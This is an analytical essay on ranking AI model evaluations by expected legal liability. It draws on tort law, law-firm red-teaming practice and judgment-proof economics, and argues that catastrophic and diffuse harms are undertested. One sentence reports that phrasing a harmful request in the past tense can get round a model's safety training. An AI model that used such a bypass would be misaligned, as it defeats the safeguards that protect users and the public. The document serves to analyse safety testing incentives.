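# How liability-driven evaluation priorities neglect harms no defendant could ever pay for

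## Legal exposure as a way to choose which AI tests to run

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a structured attempt to find out what the model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are scored sets of tasks. In others, called red teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it to give dangerous instructions or falsely accuse a living person of crimes. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and often again afterwards. They cannot run every test that might be worthwhile, so they need a way to rank them. One way is to ask how much each harm would cost the company in court. A developer that does this looks first for the harms most likely to lead to a lawsuit and a large payment. The worry is that harms too large for any company to pay for would rank low, although they matter most to everyone else.

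Money is the smaller part of the problem, at least for the biggest companies, which can afford the computing bill. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* guessed that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the leading developers and their cloud partners are together spending hundreds of billions.

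Skilled testers and time before launch are scarce. Outside testers sometimes get three weeks or less with a new model. That suits the release schedule, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that it usually leaves them no time to design new methods or re-run failed tests. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, showed that agents score higher when testers let them use more computing power, so a developer has to decide how thoroughly to test as well as what to test for. Even careful testing misses things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get round a model's safety training.

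*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes that when two tests are about equally informative, only the less burdensome one is necessary. This fairly technical rule helps a developer choose between tests for the same risk, but it doesn't help the developer decide whether to spend its last free week on copyright tests or computer worm tests. Legal exposure is one way to make that choice.

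### How a harm becomes a payment

Tort law allows people who suffer harm to sue those responsible. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges made most of it. The most common claim is negligence, which makes people liable only for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the claimant must ordinarily prove a duty, a breach of that duty, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury.

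*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of how these work for AI. A company releases a powerful model without carefully checking how criminals might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, someone uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of property damage. Suppose a business whose machines the worm wrecked sues the developer.

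Duty is easy to establish because everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. To prove breach, the business must show that the developer fell short of reasonable care. Courts treat departure from an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of breach, so the business has an argument if the developer skipped a test that all its competitors run. Causation is harder to prove. The business must show that the damage would not have happened without the breach, and that the two are closely enough connected in law, which usually means that the developer could have foreseen the injury. The developer will argue that a criminal did the damage. That defense tends to work when the misuse was unforeseeable, but van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts would find it foreseeable, partly because AI companies themselves warn of it.

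If the claim succeeds, the court awards damages, a sum meant to put the claimant back where they were before the injury. Damages can cover pain and suffering as well as bills. A court may add punitive damages for especially bad conduct, which go beyond the claimant's loss to punish or deter. Few cases reach judgment, because the parties settle most viable claims first.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and in part to makers of defective products. Neither category clearly covers AI developers today. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that plainly applies to them, and that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. The law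 is still new, and the first substantial group of suits over general-purpose models mostly concerns suicides or delusions among chatbot users. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five of these suits.

Companies can also pass some of the risk to an insurer, which charges a regular premium for liability insurance and pays claims against the company up to a limit. Insurance can make a firm less careful because someone else now bears the loss, an effect economists call moral hazard, but it can also make a firm more careful if the insurer charges more to firms that skip precautions. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024, public information did not show to what extent frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, had such insurance. What insurers actually check is also disputed.

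### Expected legal exposure

With these pieces in place the ranking rule is simple to write down. Expected legal exposure is

E = p × q × D

where p is the chance that a harm occurs, q is the chance that the harm, once it has occurred, leads to a paid judgment or settlement, and D is the amount the defendant would then pay. The developer estimates E for each harm and tests for the largest first.

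Suppose a shopping assistant is 90 per cent likely to misquote prices on a scale that matters, and one time in ten this leads to a $1 million payout. Its exposure is 0.9 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $90,000. Suppose also that a chatbot for patients has a 5 per cent chance of giving someone a dangerous dose, and six times in ten this leads to a $10 million payout. Its exposure is 0.05 × 0.6 × $10 million, or $300,000. A company with time for only one test would check for dangerous doses, which is sensible enough here, although the pricing error is eighteen times as likely. Strictly, a test is worth only the exposure it would remove, minus its own cost, and limits on what the company could pay change the calculation further.

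The factor q is important but easy to overlook. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions through its developer's carelessness and defrauds a customer. The customer would recover nothing under existing negligence doctrine, which recognises a duty to guard against purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. For negligence claims, q is therefore roughly zero, even though the harm is real and the developer was clearly careless.

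### Legal red teaming

Some law firms sell a service that is the closest thing in practice to ranking by exposure. In *Legal red teaming*, Blair, Buckley and colleagues (2024) describe the method used by their firm, DLA Piper. Lawyers first identify the areas of law that apply to the product's intended use, then sort the risks into one category for each area. An assistant on a consumer-goods website gets categories for consumer protection and product liability, but generally none for financial services.

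The lawyers then write prompts meant to draw out answers that could create liability under each heading. Blair and colleagues compare this to taking a deposition: the lawyer asks the same thing several ways and follows up on unguarded answers. The team scores each answer from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical risk). A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a second AI system produces thousands of variations on the prompts that worked. A third, trained on the lawyers' scores and written reasons, grades the replies. Lawyers check a sample of those grades and revise the scoring guide where they disagree. The developer receives the worst answers and adds safeguards, and the team can test again.

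A year later, DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) said the clients for this testing were Fortune 100 and 500 companies building or adopting tools with expected audiences of millions: a virtual shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and for physicians, and a company-wide office assistant. The testers looked for breaches of consumer protection and unfair competition law, drug regulations, children's privacy rules and intellectual property rights. They also looked for chatbots practising medicine without a licence, and for remarks about politics or the client's brand that could make headlines.

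DLA Piper openly gives a financial reason for this testing. In its sales sheet for retailers, *Legal red teaming for retail companies* (2025), the firm says that companies which invest in testing "could avoid far costlier enforcement actions and consumer claims". According to the sheet, the scope of the tests depends on the type of tool, its users, and the client's brand strategy and past trouble with regulators. Considering past trouble makes commercial sense, but it also favours harms that have happened before, because no company has an enforcement history for a disaster that has yet to occur.

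Another firm, ZwillGen, comes even closer to the formula. Its *How to Red Team Generative AI* (2024) advises using liability analysis to guide the test plan, which should follow "the harms most likely to cause the greatest liability", a phrase that covers both likelihood and amount. The firm's later and fuller *A Guide to Red Teaming GenAI, Part 1* (2024) is looser. Because nobody can test for every weakness, it recommends a prioritised list of harms to the business, to its customers or to its legal position. Lawyers draw up the list with data scientists, project managers, buyers and the departments that will use the system. It usually includes copyright, personal data, users' locations, bias and deceptive claims. ZwillGen says it tests finished products as well as foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built.

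These practices differ somewhat from the calculation above. A score of 5 is a lawyer's judgment of seriousness, not based on a probability or dollar figure. The firms also count regulators' fines and bad publicity, which expected legal exposure, strictly defined, leaves out. Companies also usually do legal testing alongside other testing. DLA Piper calls technical red teaming "equally important", and Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* advises companies to run the two on separate tracks with separate teams, mainly to keep the legal results confidential.

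### The case for letting the law set the list

The law can give test teams clearer targets than engineers' lists of harms do. Those lists tend to contain words like "toxicity" and "lack of transparency", and it is hard to say when a model has passed a test for those. Blair and colleagues point out that the law has narrower, defined versions of these harms. Toxicity and bias become unlawful discrimination or the infliction of distress, and a lack of transparency becomes deceptive conduct, which statutes and past cases define. These definitions reflect a society's long-standing compromises about what people may do to one another, and a test team would struggle to invent better ones in the weeks before a launch.

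Lawyers also notice problems that others miss. New York City released a chatbot to advise people on running a business there. Asked whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance, it answered that they did not. The answer was polite and clear, but a New York landlord who acted on it would break the law. A tester looking for abuse or malware would have had no reason to flag it. In *Fit for Deployment?*, the law professor Effoduh describes a similar case from a 2023 red-teaming exercise. When the model made false statements about a living person, Effoduh thought at once of defamation, while colleagues without legal training might have labeled the output "problematic".

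*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who work on red teaming, none of whom had collaborated on it with experts from outside computer science. The work can also be narrow when no lawyers are involved. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed practitioners in China, including a member of a four-person team that oversees AI-written comments on a large social media platform. Each member watches for an assigned set of keywords, and the team discusses only what is on the list. If lawyers don't decide what to test for, someone else may do so with less thought.

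Legal exposure can also help get a company to act. DLA Piper describes executives who ask for "responsible" AI without funding it, and project teams who keep lawyers away until a launch is too far along to stop. In such a company, citing a specific statute and its penalty helps make the case for testing. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the threat of damages can push a company beyond what regulators require, and that courts can judge a new kind of carelessness after the fact without waiting for a rule against it.

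Several of these sources sell the service, so their claims should be discounted somewhat. DLA Piper says it has seen red teaming reduce unwanted outputs, but it offers no measurements. A more serious concern is the precision that makes the approach attractive. Effoduh's lawyers set priorities by separating what is actionable from what is merely objectionable. Any harm for which nobody has a legal claim falls into the second category, however severe it is.

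### Three suspected blind spots

Ranking tests by legal exposure seems likely to give too little weight to three kinds of harm. The first is harm so large that damages exceed everything claimants could reach, since any further destruction adds nothing to what the developer pays. The second is harm to many people who each lose a little or cannot trace their loss to a particular model, so few will sue and the chance of payment falls towards zero. The third is harm that money cannot repair. A court can put a price on a death, or try to put one on the end of an institution, but the money restores neither.

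Lawyers who study AI have anticipated much of this problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that tort law deals badly with very large harms, widely scattered harms and harms to society at large, such as election interference. They conclude that even a perfectly calibrated system would leave developers with too little reason to avoid these harms. Their argument is about a company's care in general, so it extends to neglected tests only if legal exposure decides which tests the company runs.

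Little published evidence supports that assumption. ZwillGen's sentence about the greatest liability is the most explicit statement of the principle, but it is a law firm's advice to clients. DLA Piper's reports show large companies paying to have particular products examined in this way, not a frontier developer ordering its whole testing programme by legal exposure. Ren and colleagues show that employers' priorities shape what red teams look for, but not that fear of lawsuits sets those priorities. The neglect of harms no defendant could pay for is therefore a prediction, which should hold to the extent that exposure determines the order of tests. Some evidence already counts against it, since by 2024 several frontier developers had begun testing their models for dangerous capabilities without a court judgment requiring them to.

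## How limited ability to pay changes the value of a test

In the formula for expected legal exposure, D stood for what the defendant would pay. In many lawsuits that is close to the harm done, but nobody can pay more than they have. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how this limit affects safety. They call a defendant who cannot pay in full judgment-proof. Someone with $30,000 loses all of it whether they cause an accident with $30,000 of damage or one with $100,000. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, concluded that such a person will treat the two accidents as equally costly when deciding how careful to be.

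Shavell's business example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, because most of the possible loss would fall on other people. If it does build, it may also spend too little on safety. An AI developer faces similar decisions about whether to release a model and how thoroughly to test it first.

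### Care under strict liability

Start with a firm that could pay for any accident, and assume it cares only about its average costs. It spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, quickly at first and then more slowly, because the firm takes the most effective precautions first. An accident does harm H. Under strict liability the firm pays for every accident, so it chooses x to minimise

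x + p(x) × H

This is also the total cost to society, since it includes both the cost of preventing accidents and the cost of those that still happen. The firm therefore takes the right amount of care, x\*. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, so −p′(x\*) × H = 1, where p′ is the slope of p. Shavell's later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), credits this result to Brown (1973).

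Now suppose the firm can pay at most A. It minimises

x + p(x) × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) means whichever of the two is smaller. If A is at least as large as H, nothing changes. If A is smaller, the firm stops spending when −p′(x) × A = 1, as Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, set out. Because A is smaller than H, that condition holds only where p is still falling steeply, which means at a lower x. The firm stops while another dollar of care would still prevent more than a dollar of harm. The smaller A is, the sooner it stops, and Shavell shows that a firm with little enough to lose takes no care at all.

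*Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2004) gives a simple example, restated here in dollar terms. Suppose an accident is certain if a firm spends nothing on care, and each $1 million of care removes about 63 per cent of the remaining risk. If the harm would be $100 million, the right amount to spend is about $4.6 million, which lowers the probability of an accident to 1 per cent. A firm that can pay only $50 million spends $3.9 million and leaves the probability at 2 per cent. It saves $700,000 on care but adds $1 million to the expected harm. A firm that can pay only $30 million spends $3.4 million and leaves the probability at 3.3 per cent.

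### Why negligence works better, and when it stops working

Suppose courts applying a negligence rule set the standard of reasonable care at x\*. The firm can meet the standard, spend x\* and owe nothing. If it falls short, it may as well choose x₁, the level of care it would choose under strict liability. Its average cost is then x₁ + p(x₁) × A.

For the firm with $50 million, meeting the standard costs $4.6 million. Falling short costs $3.9 million in care plus a 2 per cent chance of losing $50 million, for an expected total of $4.9 million. The firm therefore meets the standard, even though it could pay for only half the harm. The firm with $30 million would spend $3.4 million on care and expect to lose another $1 million. Its total of $4.4 million is less than the $4.6 million cost of meeting the standard, so it falls short. In Ganuza and Gomez's example, firms stop meeting the standard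 when their ability to pay drops to about 37 per cent of the harm, here about $37 million.

The percentage depends on how quickly care reduces risk, but the critical level is always below H. When A equals H, a firm that falls short pays at least x\* + p(x\*) × H, while a firm that meets the standard pays only x\*. That leaves a gap of at least p(x\*) × H in favour of meeting it. As A falls, the gap closes gradually, and the firm changes its mind only at the level A′ where the two options cost the same:

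x\* = x₁ + p(x₁) × A′

Shavell's explanation is that proper care removes liability altogether under negligence, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely, so the reward for the last bit of care is much bigger under negligence. Summers analysed this point in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), published after Shavell had drafted an earlier version of the 1986 paper.

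Negligence is the kind of tort liability that plainly applies to AI developers today. But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that the standard model leaves out the causation requirement, which excuses a careless firm for accidents that proper care would not have prevented. When the firm with $50 million falls short of the standard, it leaves a 2 per cent risk. Proper care would have left 1 per cent, so half of its accidents would have happened anyway, and its expected bill for falling short drops from $1 million to $500,000. Falling short now costs $4.4 million in total, less than the $4.6 million it costs to meet the standard, so this firm skimps too.

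In the simplest version of the model, the causation requirement removes negligence's advantage over strict liability for every firm with A below H. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that for other kinds of precaution, negligence can still be better than strict liability or can be worse. Courts also have to know which accidents proper care would have prevented, and Shavell doubts in his survey that they often have enough information to tell. Real incentives probably lie between those in the two versions of the model.

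### The value of a test

These economists were writing about accidents in general, and none of them put a value on an AI test. The formulas that follow extend their model and are not a published result. Suppose a test, together with the fixes the developer makes because of it, lowers the chance of some harm by Δp. If q is again the chance of payment, then

value to the developer = Δp × q × min(H, A)

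value to society = Δp × H

For simplicity, assume that running the test does not change q, although a record of what a developer knew can matter a great deal in court.

The developer's formula fits strict liability directly. It also fits negligence if a court would have required the test and would hold the developer liable only for accidents the test would have prevented. If the court couldn't separate those accidents from the rest, skipping a required test would expose the developer to the full p × q × min(H, A), and running it would be worth more. If no court would expect a reasonable developer to run the test, skipping it isn't negligent, and running it has no value in this calculation. That could easily happen with a new kind of test for a new danger.

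In an example with invented numbers, a developer can pay at most $50 billion and has three tests to choose from. Each test costs $10 million and halves the risk it covers. The first is for the kinds of injury people already sue over, such as those caused by a chatbot giving users dangerous medical advice. The second is for a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic. The third is for a diffuse loss, in which millions of people each lose a little money.

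| Hazard | Risk without the test | Harm | q | Value to developer | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litigated injuries | 50% | $1 billion | 0.5 | $125 million | $250 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $5 trillion | 0.5 | $12.5 million | $2.5 billion |
| Diffuse loss | 50% | $2 billion | 0.02 | $10 million | $500 million |

Halving a 0.1 per cent risk lowers it by 0.0005. The catastrophe test is therefore worth $12.5 million to the developer (0.0005 × 0.5 × $50 billion) and $2.5 billion to society (0.0005 × $5 trillion).

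The injuries test ranks first for the developer but last for society. A developer with time for only one test would run it, and society would lose the chance of a benefit ten times as large. A developer with plenty of time would also run the catastrophe test, but only just. That test would not be worth its $10 million cost to the developer if q for the catastrophe were below 0.4 or A were below $40 billion. The diffuse-loss test only breaks even for the developer, although all three tests are worth much more to society than they cost.

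Nobody can say with any confidence that the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent rather than 0.01 or 1 per cent. A different figure would change the order in which the developer ranks the tests: at 1 per cent, with everything else the same, the catastrophe test would also be worth $125 million to the developer. But Δp appears in both formulas, so it does not affect the share of a test's social value that reaches the developer. That share is

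q × min(H, A) / H

This separates the effect of the limit on payment from the effect of the chance of escaping payment. For the injuries test, the developer could pay the whole $1 billion, so the entire gap comes from the half of cases in which it pays nothing, and it keeps half of the social value. For the diffuse loss, the limit on payment again makes no difference, but the developer pays only one time in fifty, so it keeps one fiftieth. For the catastrophe, the chance of escape cuts the value in half and the limit on payment cuts it by a further factor of 100, leaving one two-hundredth.

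Even if the developer were certain to face a successful claim after a catastrophe, the test would be worth only $25 million to it. If q stayed at one half but there were no limit on what the developer could pay, the test would be worth $1.25 billion. The limit therefore causes most of the problem. A richer developer would not help with the diffuse loss, because the problem there is that so few people would sue successfully.

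If A rises tenfold, to $500 billion, the values of the injuries and diffuse-loss tests stay the same, but the value of the catastrophe test rises to $125 million, equal to that of the injuries test. The developer would still get only one twentieth of what the catastrophe test is worth to society.

A developer could in principle raise its ability to pay by buying liability insurance, but Shavell explains why it has little reason to. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover at a fair price, 70 per cent of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For the developer in the example, with $50 billion at stake and a possible harm of $5 trillion, the share would be 99 per cent.

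### Harms above the limit

Once H exceeds A, min(H, A) stops rising. A $60 billion disaster, a $5 trillion disaster and the end of civilisation would each cost the developer $50 billion. If all three are equally likely to happen and equally likely to lead to payment, they rank equally by legal exposure, so a developer following that ranking would have no reason to test for the worst of them first.

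Limited ability to pay also removes the incentive to make a disaster smaller. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) separates precautions that make an accident less likely from precautions that limit the damage. On a ship, for example, good navigation equipment prevents wrecks, while lifeboats save people after one. An owner whose ability to pay is far below the cost of a wreck gains nothing from lifeboats, because a wreck would take everything the owner has with or without them. For precautions that only reduce the size of the harm, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that the owner either takes the right amount of care and stays able to pay, or takes none.

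For an AI developer, the equivalent of a lifeboat might be a drill to test how fast it could stop a computer worm built with its model. Suppose the drill and the repairs that followed would cut the harm from $5 trillion to $500 billion without making the worm any less likely. If the chance of such a worm is 0.1 per cent, society would gain $4.5 billion on average. The developer can pay at most $50 billion, so it would gain nothing unless the drill brought the harm below that amount.

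Dari Mattiacci and de Geest also find that an owner who has skimped on lifeboats may spend too much on navigation. A wreck costs the owner more without lifeboats, so the owner gains more by preventing one. A developer in the same position might test carefully whether its model could start a disaster but hardly test whether anyone could contain it.

A chance of escaping liability has a different effect. If a firm pays for only one harm in fifty, but pays in full when it does, halving the harm still halves its expected bill, so it always has some reason to reduce the harm, though too little. Courts could in theory make up for this by multiplying damages. Shavell's survey gives the rule of dividing the harm by the chance that the injurer pays. No multiplier helps with the catastrophe, because the developer has already lost everything it can lose. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that limited assets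 and escaped lawsuits, which economists had often treated as the same problem, are equivalent only in the standard model, where care takes effort rather than money and changes only the probability of an accident.

### Could a judgment-proof firm take too much care?

Shavell assumed that care costs effort rather than money. That suits a driver who has to pay attention, since paying attention doesn't make the driver any poorer. Tests, however, cost money. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that this can overturn the basic result under strict liability. A firm that spends x on care has only A − x left for claimants to take, so it minimises

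x + p(x) × (A − x)

Suppose the chance of a ruinous accident is 10 per cent. A dollar the firm spends on care then costs it only 90 cents on average, because one time in ten it would have lost that dollar anyway. Miceli and Segerson describe this discount as a subsidy to care, and it can outweigh the effect of limited assets, in which case the firm spends more than x\*. Beard also found that a richer firm does not always take more care than a poorer one.

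The logic is sound, but in the catastrophe example the effect is tiny. After the test, the chance that a catastrophe happens and leads to payment is 0.05 per cent × 0.5, or one in 4,000, so the $10 million test gets a subsidy of $2,500. Beard's effect matters only if ruin is fairly likely, and nobody is suggesting that developers should ignore likely catastrophes. Van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, similarly found that, for firms in general, excess care requires quite specific assumptions and is probably too small to matter much even when those assumptions hold.

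In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) had made the more basic objection that Beard's firm is irrational to keep spare cash where claimants can take it. They argued that a firm that might go bankrupt should pay its profits out to shareholders as soon as it earns them. Every dollar it spends on care then leaves shareholders with a dollar less, so the discount on care disappears. This argument fits a mature company better than a fast-growing one that needs to keep its money in the business, so it may not describe many AI developers. Either way, the discount would be negligible for a rare catastrophe.

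Beard's result is also reassuring only about some precautions. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004), a follow-up, found that firms may overspend only on measures that make an accident less likely, never on those that only reduce its size. A developer would still have no reason to pay for the containment drill.

Whether care costs money or effort also affects which legal rule works better. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that judgment-proof injurers take more care under negligence when care costs effort, but more under strict liability when it costs money. The second result holds for companies as well as individuals. A strictly liable firm is more likely to lose its remaining assets, so it gets a bigger discount on what it spends on care beforehand. Miceli and Segerson, however, found that negligence leads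 to the right level of care over a wider range of assets even when care costs money. MacMinn included the rule that excuses a careless firm for accidents it could not have prevented, and they left it out, so much of the disagreement is about how courts handle causation.

Testing an AI system takes money for computing power and outside contractors, and it also takes engineers' attention in the last weeks before a launch. *Judgment proofness and the choice between monetary and nonmonetary care* models a firm that chooses how much money and effort to put into preventing harm. It finds that spending can exceed the ideal level under both strict liability and negligence, and that giving a firm more assets can sometimes make society worse off. The second finding is a reason not to assume that a richer developer is always safer. Both findings are about what can happen, and neither shows that the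 effect would be large for a rare disaster.

### Future profits and survival

A company can also lose more than the money claimants could reach. In the model of van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, bankruptcy costs shareholders the value of the firm, which depends on the profits they expect. Suppose the developer in the example is worth $500 billion to its owners, although claimants could reach only $50 billion, and that a catastrophe would destroy the company whether or not anyone sued. The catastrophe test would then be worth 0.0005 × $500 billion, or $250 million, to the owners, which is twice the legal value of the injuries test.

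This is a serious objection to any claim that self-interest must lead developers to neglect catastrophes. A developer that considers its own survival could put the catastrophe test first, and this may be one reason why some began testing for dangerous capabilities before any court required it. But a developer that ranked its tests only by legal exposure would ignore its future profits, and so would neglect the catastrophe even though its shareholders would want the test. Counting future profits also raises the limit on what the owners can lose without removing it. In the example, they still count only a tenth of what the test is worth to society, and they lose the same amount from any harm large enough to destroy the company.

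Customer demand also favours the injuries test. Shavell's survey explains that when customers can see how risky a firm's product is, the firm has a reason to make it safer even without liability, because customers will pay more for a safer product. If customers know only the average risk across all firms, a single firm gains nothing by improving. So to the extent that buyers can compare chatbots, the market adds to the pressure to test for injuries to users. It adds much less pressure to test for pandemic risk, because most of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

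A firm can also change its ability to pay. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Van 't Veld and colleagues describe how the industry reacted. Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would cut back shipments to the United States in vessels they owned or managed. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil until it reached their plants, and to bear the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Shipowners could also put each ship in a separate company, so that a claim for a spill could not reach the rest of the fleet. The share of ocean-going tankers trading in the United States that belonged to one-ship companies rose from 29.6 per cent in 1980 to 45.5 per cent in 1991. Most of that period came before the Act, so the Act can't explain the whole rise.

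An AI developer could try something similar by putting a risky model into a subsidiary with few assets. If that cut A from $50 billion to $5 billion, and courts respected the arrangement, the legal value of the catastrophe test would fall from $12.5 million to $1.25 million, while the test would still cost $10 million.

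## How much money claimants could reach after an AI catastrophe

The $50 billion limit in the example was invented. No company's accounts show the real limit, because it depends on who else the company owes after a disaster, what its property would then sell for, and whether anyone still wants to do business with it. Cash is the easiest part to count. Net assets, meaning everything a company owns minus everything it owes, are a broader measure but include things that may be hard to sell. Market value, the total price of the company's shares, is usually much larger than either, but claimants cannot simply seize it.

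### Cash and competing debts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October 2026, shortly before it went public. Tully (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the money on hand at $131 billion. According to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies that held more cash at the end of June.

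In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling about 956 million shares at $83 each, for $79.4 billion before fees. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives a larger figure of $81.3 billion, which matches the whole offering, including shares that existing owners sold for themselves. If Anthropic had not spent much of its reserve since June, the sale left it with roughly $200 billion.

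In the example, raising the developer's ability to pay fourfold, from $50 billion to $200 billion, would raise the legal value of the catastrophe test from $12.5 million to $50 million. The test for everyday injuries would still rank first, at $125 million.

Anthropic has also promised much of this money to others. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity, 70 per cent of which Anthropic cannot cancel, and Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that one equipment lease costs about $125.2 billion over five years. Most of the company's customers pay by usage, and many have made no long-term commitment. If a disaster drove them away, Anthropic would still owe its computing bills, and it warned investors that missing some payments could put it in default on other agreements.

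Those suppliers would then compete with the victims. In an American bankruptcy, people a company has injured are normally unsecured creditors, who share whatever is left in proportion to what each is owed. Suppose $200 billion is left, victims are owed $1 trillion, and suppliers the full $441 billion that Anthropic cannot cancel. The victims would get about $139 billion, or 14 cents on the dollar. The suppliers would probably claim less than $441 billion, since they could rent the computers to someone else, but Anthropic would probably also have spent some of the $200 billion by then.

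The older technology companies have more to sell and steadier income. Their annual reports give these figures, which are somewhat dated but show the scale:

| Company | Date | Cash and marketable securities | Long-term debt | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | December 2024 | $96 billion | $11 billion | $325 billion |
| Microsoft | June 2025 | $95 billion | $40 billion | $343 billion |
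| Meta | December 2024 | $78 billion | $29 billion | $183 billion |

Alphabet and Microsoft each made about $100 billion in profit in those years, so they could pay a large judgment in instalments if their other businesses survived. Their net assets could be worth less than they appear, because they include data centres full of AI chips, which would sell for much less if the disaster had also ruined demand for AI.

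Less is known about the other two leading developers. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News. These totals are only a rough guide to what either company could pay claimants, because both spend heavily on computing.

### Why market value is a poor guide

Anthropic's share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares opened 34 per cent higher the next day, which briefly put the value above $2 trillion, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). That increase of about $500 billion gave the company no additional cash to pay claims.

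A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect, and a disaster the company caused would reduce those profits just as the claims came in. BP's shares lost more than half their value in about two months after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010. The Californian utility PG&E traded at nearly $70 a share before the wildfires of October 2017 and fell below $10 in January 2019, after it announced that it would file for bankruptcy. BP still had oil fields and PG&E still had power lines that other companies would still want, but much of an AI start-up's value lies in its algorithms, its brand and what its staff know. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that such assets often lose most of their value when a company defaults. Staff can also leave for a competitor, because California does not enforce agreements that would stop them.

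A company's market value can help it pay smaller liabilities. A company worth $1.5 trillion could raise $20 billion by selling new shares equal to about 1.3 per cent of its value. But if claims exceeded everything the company was worth, few investors would buy new shares because their money would go to the claimants.

Claimants ordinarily can't collect from a company's shareholders either, even rich ones. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of one class of its shares as mainly strategic business partners. Those partners could lose their investment, but they would not ordinarily owe claimants anything more. Trout counts Musk's personal fortune, then about $374 billion, as one reason xAI was less likely than other start-ups to leave victims unpaid. But that fortune would help victims only if Musk chose to rescue the company or a court held him personally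 liable.

### Up to $20 billion of insurance

Companies that need very large amounts of liability cover buy it in layers from many insurers, an arrangement called a tower. Trout estimates that the largest towers, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low tens of billions of dollars and "certainly no greater than $20 billion". American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of around $1.1 trillion, but it has to support all the cover they have sold, which Trout roughly estimates at $30 trillion to $45 trillion.

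Trout then asks which AI developers could pay a sudden $20 billion liability. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He is unsure about Anthropic and OpenAI, which had few assets to sell but might have been able to raise more money if their investors stayed calm. He thinks xAI was more likely to be able to pay, partly because it controlled a supercomputer whose chips alone might be worth $4 billion, though he does not know whether xAI owned them.

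Trout's valuations are mostly from early 2025 and already out of date. He valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. It was worth $965 billion by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and 25 times Trout's figure when it went public. It could now pay $20 billion from cash. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $852 billion in the year to March 2026. xAI, which Trout valued at $80 billion, now belongs to a much bigger company. The doubt about whether a developer could pay a $20 billion liability probably now applies mainly to smaller developers.

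But Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most insurers could cover, and he deliberately did not estimate how much damage an AI disaster might do. If the harm were $5 trillion, as in the example, every developer named here would be judgment-proof. Alphabet's net assets in the table would cover about 6 per cent, and a full $20 billion insurance tower would cover another 0.4 per cent.

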